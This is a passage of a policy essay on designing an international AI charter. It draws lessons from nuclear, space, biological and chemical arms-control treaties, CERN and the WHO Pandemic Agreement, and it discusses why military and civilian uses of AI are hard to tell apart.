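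Developers who want to publish their weights can also delay the release. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, held back that model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is long enough to discover what a model can do but far too short to fix many of the flaws it finds. A charter could require a longer delay and let defenders use the model in the meantime. This would probably work reasonably well for software flaws. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a delay would be useful only if defenders could finish their preparations before it ended. Otherwise, the weights should not be published.

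Benefit sharing carries the least risk of misuse. Countries without frontier developers could receive money, medicines or cheap AI services, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with civilian nuclear energy to states that give up nuclear weapons. But these countries would still depend on their suppliers, and a supplier that gained a decisive lead could stop providing the benefits. A government worried about this might ask for something it could keep, such as a large data centre on its own soil, but it could also use the data centre to train its own models.

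## What did the attempts to control nuclear technology show?

Nuclear reactors raised the same problem in the 1940s. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, so helping a country build reactors gives it part of what it needs to build weapons. In 1946 governments discussed putting all nuclear technology under international ownership but failed to agree. Most countries later agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament.

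### Bohr's case for openness

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the secret American and British bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. In July 1944, a year before the first test, he wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt, which he later quoted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950). Bohr thought that any American lead would be temporary and that a secret arms race would follow. He thought governments could prevent this race only by being open about their research, industry and military preparations, and that they would accept such openness only in return for a guarantee of common security.

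Bohr also thought that timing was crucial. The Soviet Union was still an ally, and an offer made before the weapon existed would look friendly, while a later one might look like coercion. The first talks would not have required sharing any secrets, because governments could have asked each other what they would do if the possibilities that physicists already discussed came true. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr wanted very early consultation partly because openness would not come naturally to the Soviet government.

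Roosevelt and Churchill decided in September 1944 to keep the atomic bomb project secret. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes how Soviet spies at Los Alamos obtained information about it anyway, so the secrecy damaged trust without protecting the information. Also in September 1944, two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

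In 1944 Bohr treated openness as one part of an agreement on control. By 1948 he wanted it to come first, and suggested that the United States offer immediate, mutual openness. He argued that the offer would be useful even if the Soviet Union refused, because refusing would make the Soviets look unsure of their own cause. Plan A's public archive of algorithms is the closest modern equivalent. The history shows that secrecy failed, but not that openness would have worked, because nobody tried Bohr's idea. The race models give some support to his earlier view that openness should be tied to an agreement, since information is most useful to rivals that have agreed to hold back.

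### Why inspection would not be enough

In January 1946 a US government committee asked five consultants, including Oppenheimer, to design a system of international control. The result, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the chairmen of the two groups. The consultants concluded unanimously that a ban on bombs would fail if it relied only on inspectors.

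The consultants' main reason for doubting inspection was rivalry between countries. Producing atomic power involves much the same steps as making a bomb, so as long as rival countries each developed atomic energy, every government would fear that the others were secretly preparing weapons. That fear would give them a reason to cheat, and the consultants thought no inspection system could cope with such pressure. Inspection also had serious practical problems. An inspector at a legal plant would have to work out what its owner intended to do with the product. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a job.

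They proposed taking the dangerous work away from individual countries and giving it to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, do all the mining, and own the refineries and stockpiles. It would run every plant that made material suitable for bombs, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. If an inspector found anyone else mining uranium, that would be enough to prove a violation, whatever the stated purpose.

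Countries could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run small research reactors. They could also build power stations that used "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought would be hard to turn into weapons. The consultants estimated that a government that seized the fuel from one such station would need two or three years to make a few bombs.

The Authority could not have defended its own plants against a host government, so the consultants proposed spreading them around the world. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs. Forethought's proposed AI project relies on the same idea, with half of its computing power outside the United States.

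Several technical assumptions in the report were wrong. Denaturing does not work as people then believed, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these early plans and their lessons for AI. By the 1950s geologists had found that uranium was more abundant than expected, which made owning all the mines unworkable. The consultants also thought nobody could reproduce the sun's nuclear reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. That mistake would have mattered least, because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off.

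The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it. They also insisted that the Authority do leading research itself, so that it would recognise new dangers. This is a good argument against putting a body that only inspects in charge of an AI treaty. Training methods change much faster than uranium enrichment did, and inspectors who had never built a frontier model might not know what to look for.

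### Releasing knowledge in stages

The plan required the United States to share nearly everything it knew about atomic energy eventually. The committee's covering letter described four stages:

1. During negotiations at the United Nations, the United States would explain enough theory for others to judge whether the plan could work.
2. When the Authority came into being, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
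3. Before it began industrial production, it would receive the engineering know-how.
4. It would learn how to build a bomb only when it was ready to take over research on explosives.

The committee estimated how much the disclosure in the first stage could speed up another country's bomb programme. If a country with enough industry, scientists and uranium could otherwise build bombs within five years, the disclosure might save it up to a year. A slower programme would gain little. The committee seems to have considered this acceptable for the sake of starting talks.

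Physical control would also extend in stages, from mines to production plants and finally to explosives. The United States could keep making bombs at first, and the letter left open when it would have to stop. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have its plants and know-how. This made the proposal fairly safe for the Americans but gave the Soviet Union good reason to distrust it.

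A charter on AI could borrow the idea of disclosing information only as each step in control is completed. For example, parties might exchange test results when they sign, but share training methods only after inspectors have accounted for every large cluster of chips. A country that left early would then have learned relatively little.

### Who goes first?

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate for the United States, and Baruch presented his version of the plan in June 1946. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes only one major change, to the punishment of violations. The UN Charter let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto penalties. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said that no veto should protect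 a country that broke its promises about atomic energy.

Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately criticised this clause as "unrealistic". It may also have been unnecessary. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the veto was probably worthless in practice, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. The United States could have made that threat without the Security Council's permission.

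The order of steps in Baruch's plan mattered more. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it began with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to reveal secrets while its rival was still armed, and the Americans could have abandoned the plan at that point with little loss.

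Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and would destroy their stocks within three months. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the time, adds that within six months each country would pass laws against violations. Measures to check compliance would come later.

According to a cable from the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946), Gromyko also wanted a committee to consider exchanging scientific information, including methods of industrial production. His proposal therefore covered both duties that this kind of charter might contain, but the United States would have carried nearly all the burden. It would have destroyed the world's only atomic bombs, and might have had to explain how it made the material for them, before anyone could check whether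 the Soviet Union was building its own.

Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could safely disclose its secrets first, because a map of Soviet mines and factories or a description of American production methods could not be taken back. Smaller steps would have reduced the risk. An American plan of December 1945 had allowed each stage to begin before the previous one was complete, which might have let the two sides make concessions at the same time. MIRI's draft treaty avoids part of the problem by giving every party the same 120 days to move its large chip clusters into declared facilities.

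A better order might still not have saved the negotiations. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Soviet archives. In July 1946 Gromyko told a UN committee that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. By November Stalin had approved a proposal for international inspection, but he was also trying to make the Soviet position look better. Forty years later, Gromyko concluded that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

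The Americans were also inflexible, as they worried about Soviet troops in Europe and would not give up their bombs without international controls. In December 1946 the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented its adoption. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were enough separate causes to make failure very likely. That seems right, so the dispute over who should go first explains why the two proposals were incompatible, but probably not why there was no deal at all.

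### The bargain that lasted

In 1953 President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons. It led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a much weaker body than the Authority. The IAEA does not own the world's mines or run its reactors. Its statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that the help it provides does not further any military purpose.

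The agency does this through safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection. A government keeps records of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them against their own measurements. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material. The system is meant to detect missing material early enough for other governments to react. The consultants had rejected a similar approach in 1946, although satellites and air sampling later made it easier to monitor countries from a distance.

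The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, built a wider bargain around these safeguards. Five articles contain most of it:

- **Article I:** Countries with nuclear weapons must not give them to anyone or help countries without them to make them.
- **Article II:** Countries without nuclear weapons must not receive or make them, or any other nuclear explosive device.
- **Article III:** Countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Exporters may supply them with such material only under safeguards.
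- **Article IV:** Every party keeps its right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all must facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.
- **Article VI:** Every party must negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and achieve nuclear disarmament.

The sharing duty in Article IV sets no amounts or deadlines, and Article VI sets no date for disarmament. Countries without the bomb made much more precise promises, which inspectors can check. A charter on AI could easily become just as lopsided, with strict limits on countries that are behind and vague promises from those that are ahead.

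### How well did it work?

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and IAEA inspectors then examined its records and sites. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union to Russia and joined the treaty as countries without nuclear weapons.

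The treaty was not the only reason for this. South Africa's government had fewer enemies to fear by then and was preparing to end apartheid, while many other countries relied on American protection. Ukraine's experience may discourage other countries from giving up nuclear weapons. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but the promise had no means of enforcement, and Russia later invaded.

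Civilian help also spread the means to make weapons. Summerscales names France, India and Pakistan as countries that received civilian nuclear help and later built bombs. India's test in 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it described the test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans every kind of nuclear explosive device, but India had never joined the treaty. An AI company or government could use the same excuse if a charter allowed "peaceful" uses without defining them.

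Countries can also leave the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It kept the nuclear expertise it had built up as a member. An AI charter would have the same problem, because a country that left could not return an algorithm. Safeguards do not solve this problem and at best give the other parties some warning.

The promise of disarmament has had mixed results. The world's arsenals grew to well over 50,000 weapons during the Cold War and then shrank greatly, but the United States and Russia still have more than 5,000 warheads each. China has more than 600, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

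Since February 2026, when New START expired, no treaty has limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. President Putin had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two countries negotiated a new agreement. President Trump declined, and his administration called for arms control that included China. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) blames Trump for this. But a deal with China would have been difficult for any American president, because China has little reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller.

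The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement on a final document. Neither the 2026 conference nor the end of New START had led to arms reduction talks by December. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable. The five permanent members of the Security Council have had a similar dialogue since 2010, which the Arms Control Association says has not produced tangible results.

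### Lessons for powerful technology

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the plans of the 1940s. The most encouraging is that proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy when a new technology is frightening enough and politics is already in upheaval. The consultants' plan went from a discussion paper in March 1946 to the basis of an American offer in June. Support can also come from people with different motives. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, backed international control only after he found the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviet Union.

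Zaidi and Dafoe's other lessons explain why such support may not last. Secrecy affected nearly every debate. Public opinion was powerful but poorly informed. Scientists shaped the proposals but were dismissed by critics as politically naive. Officials often improvised instead of following a strategy. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that a workable scheme is hard to agree on and that trying to cooperate can leave a country worse off. They think that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

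This is only one episode, and historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one. It is better evidence of how negotiations can go wrong than of whether an AI treaty would succeed. The differences between nuclear technology and AI are at least as important as the similarities for judging a treaty's chances.

### Is AI like nuclear technology?

Nuclear control depends on scarce materials, because even someone who knows how a bomb works can't build one without enriched uranium or plutonium. Summerscales observes that every non-proliferation scheme since the Baruch Plan has focused on restricting materials more than information. A trained AI model is itself information, so a thief can copy the weights while the owner keeps the original, and inspectors who count the owner's stock will find nothing missing.

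For controlling AI, advanced chips are the best available substitute for uranium. They may be easier to control in some ways, because they become obsolete within years, whereas a country can store uranium almost indefinitely. Several of the AI proposals use chips much as the consultants wanted to use uranium. Under MAGIC, for example, a large training run outside the consortium would be illegal whatever its purpose.

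But the computing needed to train an AI system with a given ability keeps falling. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. If that requirement had fallen threefold every year, the rate that MIRI uses for AI training, a similar bomb would have needed about one gram ten years later, too little for any system of material accounts to track.

Chips also have many more everyday uses than uranium had in 1946. The consultants could propose international ownership of every uranium mine partly because the metal had little commercial value. An international body that owned every advanced chip would control much of the world's computing, and companies and governments would resist this far more strongly.

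Governments owned and paid for nuclear technology in its early decades, while private companies lead the development of AI. This difference seems manageable because private companies now build and run many reactors under national laws, and governments could license AI developers in a similar way.

Deciding what a charter should forbid may be harder for AI than for nuclear technology. A nuclear explosive is a distinct device, and new instructions cannot turn a power station into one. A general-purpose AI model can switch from civilian to military work in the same building, so an agency that only kept accounts of equipment, as the IAEA does of nuclear material, would not detect the change.

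Zaidi and Dafoe also note that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can survive an attack and still retaliate. A government in that position can accept a limit on its arsenal without becoming defenceless. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. The United States and China have not agreed on limits even for nuclear weapons, and the leader in AI would have less reason to think it already had enough.

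## Have other treaties combined openness with limits on military use?

Treaties on Antarctica, outer space, a physics laboratory, and biological and chemical weapons all limit military activity and require some sharing of knowledge. Some have lasted more than sixty years, so the two duties can coexist. But none of these treaties requires a country to hand over technology it considers important to its security, and most ban things the leading powers did not much want at the time.

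### Places that armies did not need

In *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to use Antarctica "for peaceful purposes only". Article I bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, although armed forces may supply people and equipment for research. Article III requires the parties to exchange scientific plans, staff and results, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable".

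The rules on notice and inspection have no such exception. Under Article VII, each party must tell the others in advance about its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring. Observers may enter any station at any time and fly over any part of the continent. The original twelve parties can appoint observers, and so can parties that joined later while they do substantial research there.

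These rules are strict, but the parties gave up little by accepting them. No government depended on Antarctica for its defence in 1959, and a few stations on the ice are hard to disguise. Article IV also left existing territorial claims unchanged and banned new ones, so no country had to give up a claim to join.

The *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), usually called the Outer Space Treaty, sets similar limits for the Moon and other celestial bodies, where it bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. In orbit it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, so spy satellites, military communications and conventional weapons remain legal there. By 1967 both superpowers relied on spy satellites, and neither had a pressing need for a base on the Moon.

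Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about the "nature, conduct, locations and results" of their space activities, with the same exception as the Antarctic Treaty's clause on science. The International Institute of Space Law's *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty* (2026) counts only slightly more than sixty submissions that refer to the article, or about one a year from all states combined. The treaty sets no format or deadline for reporting and no penalty for failing to report. States rarely report military missions, and when they report dual-use ones, they usually describe only the civilian side. Many states publish information on their own websites, so space activities are less secret than the count suggests, but the information is scattered and hard to search.

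The Antarctic Treaty has much stricter rules for disclosing information that reveals a breach than for sharing scientific knowledge. The Outer Space Treaty has similarly strict disclosure rules only for celestial bodies, where parties must open their stations to visitors from other countries that give reasonable notice and offer the same access. It gives countries no such right to inspect satellites. An AI charter could follow the Antarctic approach by requiring reports that show compliance and setting looser rules for exchanging research.

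Two other clauses of the Outer Space Treaty may be more useful for AI than Article XI. Article V requires states to report immediately any phenomenon they discover in space that could endanger astronauts, even when reporting is inconvenient. This is close to a duty to report AI incidents. Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continuously supervise them. A charter would need a similar rule for AI developers.

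### A shared laboratory

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) set up CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A single sentence of the convention bars CERN from work "for military requirements" and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

Both duties bind the laboratory but leave its members largely free. Britain had tested an atomic bomb the year before the convention opened for signature, and continued its weapons programme as a member. Members must make it easier to exchange scientific and technical information, but none has to reveal anything it judges contrary to its security interests.

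The laboratory was attractive because few European countries could have paid for its largest machines on their own. Members contribute according to national income but have one vote each, whereas votes in Intelsat depended on use of the network. Members can choose which research programmes to join but must take part in at least one basic programme. A country that joins late pays a special contribution towards equipment the others have already bought. An AI project might need a similar rule to stop governments from waiting for others to take the early risks and then joining cheaply.

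CERN's subject also made openness easy. Research on high-energy particles has few direct military uses, so members lose little when the laboratory publishes it. Some researchers and politicians have called for a "CERN for AI", but a laboratory that published every advance in training general-purpose models would help armed forces everywhere. MAGIC, the proposed international AI developer, would avoid giving this help by keeping its research secret, but it would lack the openness that makes CERN an appealing example.

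### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. Article III forbids parties to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Article X, quoted in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *International Cooperation and Assistance*, commits them to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty uses the same phrase.

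These articles conflict because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. *BWC Article X* (2025) says that each state decides for itself what the duty to exchange requires. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refused exports, while exporting countries want the final say. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from talks in Geneva, calls this probably the most challenging issue there, after decades of disagreement. A charter that promised to share AI while its leading members restricted sales of advanced chips would almost certainly cause the same argument.

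Western governments accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections partly because they thought they were giving up little. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, when its officials considered them unreliable and the country already had nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

The Soviet government was one of three responsible for keeping the official texts of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it evidently thought the weapons were worth having. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which appeared to make medicines and vaccines but also developed weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist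 who defected to Britain in 1989, described the programme's scale, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed.

This is the most worrying precedent for a military limit on AI. A very large programme survived for years inside institutions with a plausible civilian purpose, and outsiders learned its scale from a defector. Biological weapons are also relatively easy to conceal, as the convention's support staff acknowledge (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025).

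### Reports that nobody checks

In 1986 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) agreed to exchange annual reports on matters such as laboratories and unusual outbreaks, and in 1991 they added defence research and vaccine factories. The first reports, in 1987, did not expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was still running. Shearer, Potter and colleagues explain in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024) that the reports are not legally binding and that, until 2021, fewer than half of the parties submitted one in any year.

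Participation has improved since then. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024, about 60% of the parties. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties had reported for that year, according to the Implementation Support Unit. But the rising number of reports is weak evidence of openness. Of the 104 national reports that Shearer and colleagues count for 2023, only 31 are public, and nobody is formally responsible for analysing them. CBW Events notes broad agreement that the reports are not detailed enough to judge compliance.

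The convention has no organisation to enforce it. Its support unit has four staff, who mainly run meetings, collect reports and help countries carry out the treaty. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a legally binding system of checks, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and could expose commercial secrets and defensive research, and AI developers could make nearly the same objection.

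A new working group has met since 2023 and can adopt recommendations only by consensus. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the annual meeting in December 2025 could not agree on its programme of work or rules of procedure. By late August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the working group's report. The remaining disputes were harder, and the group's last scheduled session was due to begin on 7 December. According to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, the United States promoted an initiative in 2025 to use AI to help monitor the convention.

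Still, CBW Events argues that the convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. That seems plausible, but the treaty's effect is hard to separate from the fact that most armies had little use for weapons that might infect their own soldiers.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has much stronger checks. Members had to declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them. They then had to destroy the weapons, and destroy or convert the factories, while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. The convention also requires members to exchange chemicals, equipment and information for permitted purposes, in nearly the same words as Article X of the BWC.

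Under the ban, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has a permitted use for it and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War, but factories now use it to make plastics. Companies must therefore declare plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them. The rules are strictest for chemicals with few peaceful uses, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total.

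Many chemical companies supported the inspection system rather than fighting it. The convention protects confidential information that inspectors see, and it bans trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, so companies that wanted to keep exporting had good reason to want their own governments to join. The end of the Cold War also helped, as did the fact that armies had become less interested in chemical weapons, which work poorly against troops with protective equipment.

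By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, eleven years after the extended deadline.

The convention has been less successful against governments that hid or used weapons. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force carried out further chemical attacks, including one with chlorine in Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, less than a year after the OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile. Russia denied it. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no government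 did so in the convention's first 25 years.

The chemical and biological treaties differ partly because the weapons differ physically. A useful chemical arsenal weighs many tonnes and needs factories and storage, while a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large one. Inspectors could watch 72,000 tonnes of chemicals go into incinerators, but they could not have confirmed in the same way that the Soviet Union had destroyed all its anthrax.

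### Samples in return for vaccines

The Pandemic Agreement does not limit military use, but its negotiators have tried harder than most to agree on a fair return for countries that share. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to laboratories linked to the World Health Organization (WHO), because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia feared it could not afford. Vaccine makers needed the samples, but Indonesia received nothing for them.

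The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. An unfinished annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" would set up an exchange in which countries quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production available to WHO, including at least 10% as a donation.

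Governments have not agreed on the annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they do. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that in November they were aiming for May 2027. In September, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), delegates were still discussing which pathogens count as having "pandemic potential", what a country must do when it finds one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. The United States, home to several large vaccine makers, left the negotiations in 2025.

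An AI charter would have to settle similar questions about which capabilities count as dangerous, when the duty to report begins and who receives the information. Negotiators have found such questions hard to settle even for viruses, which scientists can at least identify and sequence.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

Four conditions help to explain why governments accepted these bargains, and most of the treaties had at least two of them.

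| Agreement | Low military value at the time | Sites that others could see | Shared facility | Payment for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outer Space Treaty | On the Moon, but not in orbit | Partly | No | No |
| CERN Convention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Use of the machines |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Western governments thought so | Rarely | No | A vague promise of exchange |
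| Chemical Weapons Convention | Falling | Large stockpiles and factories | No | Access to trade |
| Pandemic Agreement | No military limit | No | No | Vaccines and treatments, once governments agree on the annex |

Frontier AI most clearly fails to meet the condition of low military value. Governments expect AI to matter greatly in war, and its value to armed forces is rising. A charter that reserved all frontier AI for peaceful purposes, as the Antarctic Treaty does for a continent, would therefore require far more of the leading powers than any treaty discussed here. A more modest charter could follow the Outer Space Treaty and ban only the uses that no major power badly wants. This would be easier to agree on but would leave most military AI unrestricted.

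A data centre big enough to train a frontier model is at least as hard to hide as a chemical factory, and inspectors could visit it under rules that protect trade secrets. But this comparison becomes less accurate as training gets cheaper, and controlling older capabilities will become more like controlling biological weapons. Copied weights resemble a vial of bacteria more than a chemical stockpile, because destroying the known copies does little to show that no others exist.

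No shared facility for frontier AI exists. The United States and China can each pay for their own, so they have much less reason to join one than European governments had when they agreed to create CERN in 1953. The reasoning behind CERN applies better to middle-sized countries that cannot afford a frontier developer alone. They could build one together and ban military work inside it, but the ban would not restrain the United States or China.

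Offering access to frontier models in exchange for commitments looks more promising, since countries without such models want access and the leading countries could provide it. Still, the exchange would be less balanced than the one for pathogens. A poor country may find the first sample of a new virus, which a rich country's vaccine makers will need, but most countries have no equivalent to offer in AI. A few, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, have leverage because the chip industry depends on their products. The others could mainly offer restraint, inspections on their territory and access to their markets, and a leading country might not consider these enough to give access in return.

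## Can military uses of AI be separated from civilian ones?

A limit on military AI has to distinguish military uses from civilian ones, and general-purpose models make the two hard to tell apart. Negotiators could ban military bases in Antarctica because everyone knew what a base looked like, but a model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can also plan ammunition supplies for an army. A model that counts cars in satellite images can also count tanks, and then suggest which to attack first.

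There is no clear line between military and civilian AI at any of the four stages that *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines: the inputs to a model, its capabilities after training, the systems people build around it, and how those systems are deployed. Algorithms are the hardest input to classify. Computing power is a little easier, but the same chips can simulate the climate or a war. A trained model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help army medics decide whom to treat first, and a customer-service chatbot could become a tool for psychological operations. At the deployment stage, much depends on how long it takes to convert a civilian system to military use and what that costs, because a slow conversion gives other governments time to notice. General-purpose models reduce the cost of conversion.

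### Why some technologies are easier to control

Almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, so dual use alone cannot explain why governments have limited missiles but not cyber weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

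When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to see more before they can rule out cheating. Each inspection is also riskier for the host country if the technology is widely integrated into military and civilian systems, because inspectors may learn about other weapons or commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe call the worst case, where both problems occur, the "dead zone".

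| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles from about 1970 | Modest prospects, as with warships; governments rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects, as with nuclear technology; governments accept intrusive inspections | Dead zone, as with cyber weapons, and with drones since 2006 |

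Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their missile forces. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

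Military and civilian uses of satellites became harder to separate over time. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually work out what a Soviet one was for. Later spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

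Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. By their own scoring, 23 cases support it strongly, one supports it moderately, and five neither support nor contradict it. That is a good record, though they also decided how to classify each technology. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and for one of them, motor vehicles, nobody seems to have tried to negotiate limits.

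They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Any sign of a system's purpose will probably be deep in its software, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Governments would refuse, because the same algorithms may run in other weapons and in valuable products. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the theory to AI and also concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

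Nobody has a test that shows whether an AI model is meant for military or civilian use. Arms inspectors have sometimes had instruments that could make a similar distinction between weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

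Pessimism about separating military uses from civilian ones seems justified for AI as a whole. It is less clearly justified for particular uses, because governments can make a technology easier to classify by changing how they deploy it, as they did when they put missiles in silos. A charter could require armed forces to run their models only in separate, declared data centres. Other countries would then know roughly how much computing each military used, but not what it was for, and a military could cheat by renting commercial servers.

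### Four ways to write the limit

Drafters have four main designs to choose from, and a government can weaken any of them by defining a key word narrowly.

| Design | What it covers | What falls outside | How a definition could empty it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all military use | Everything armed forces do with AI, including payroll and medicine | Police, intelligence agencies and contractors, unless the text names them | A government calls the user "civilian" |
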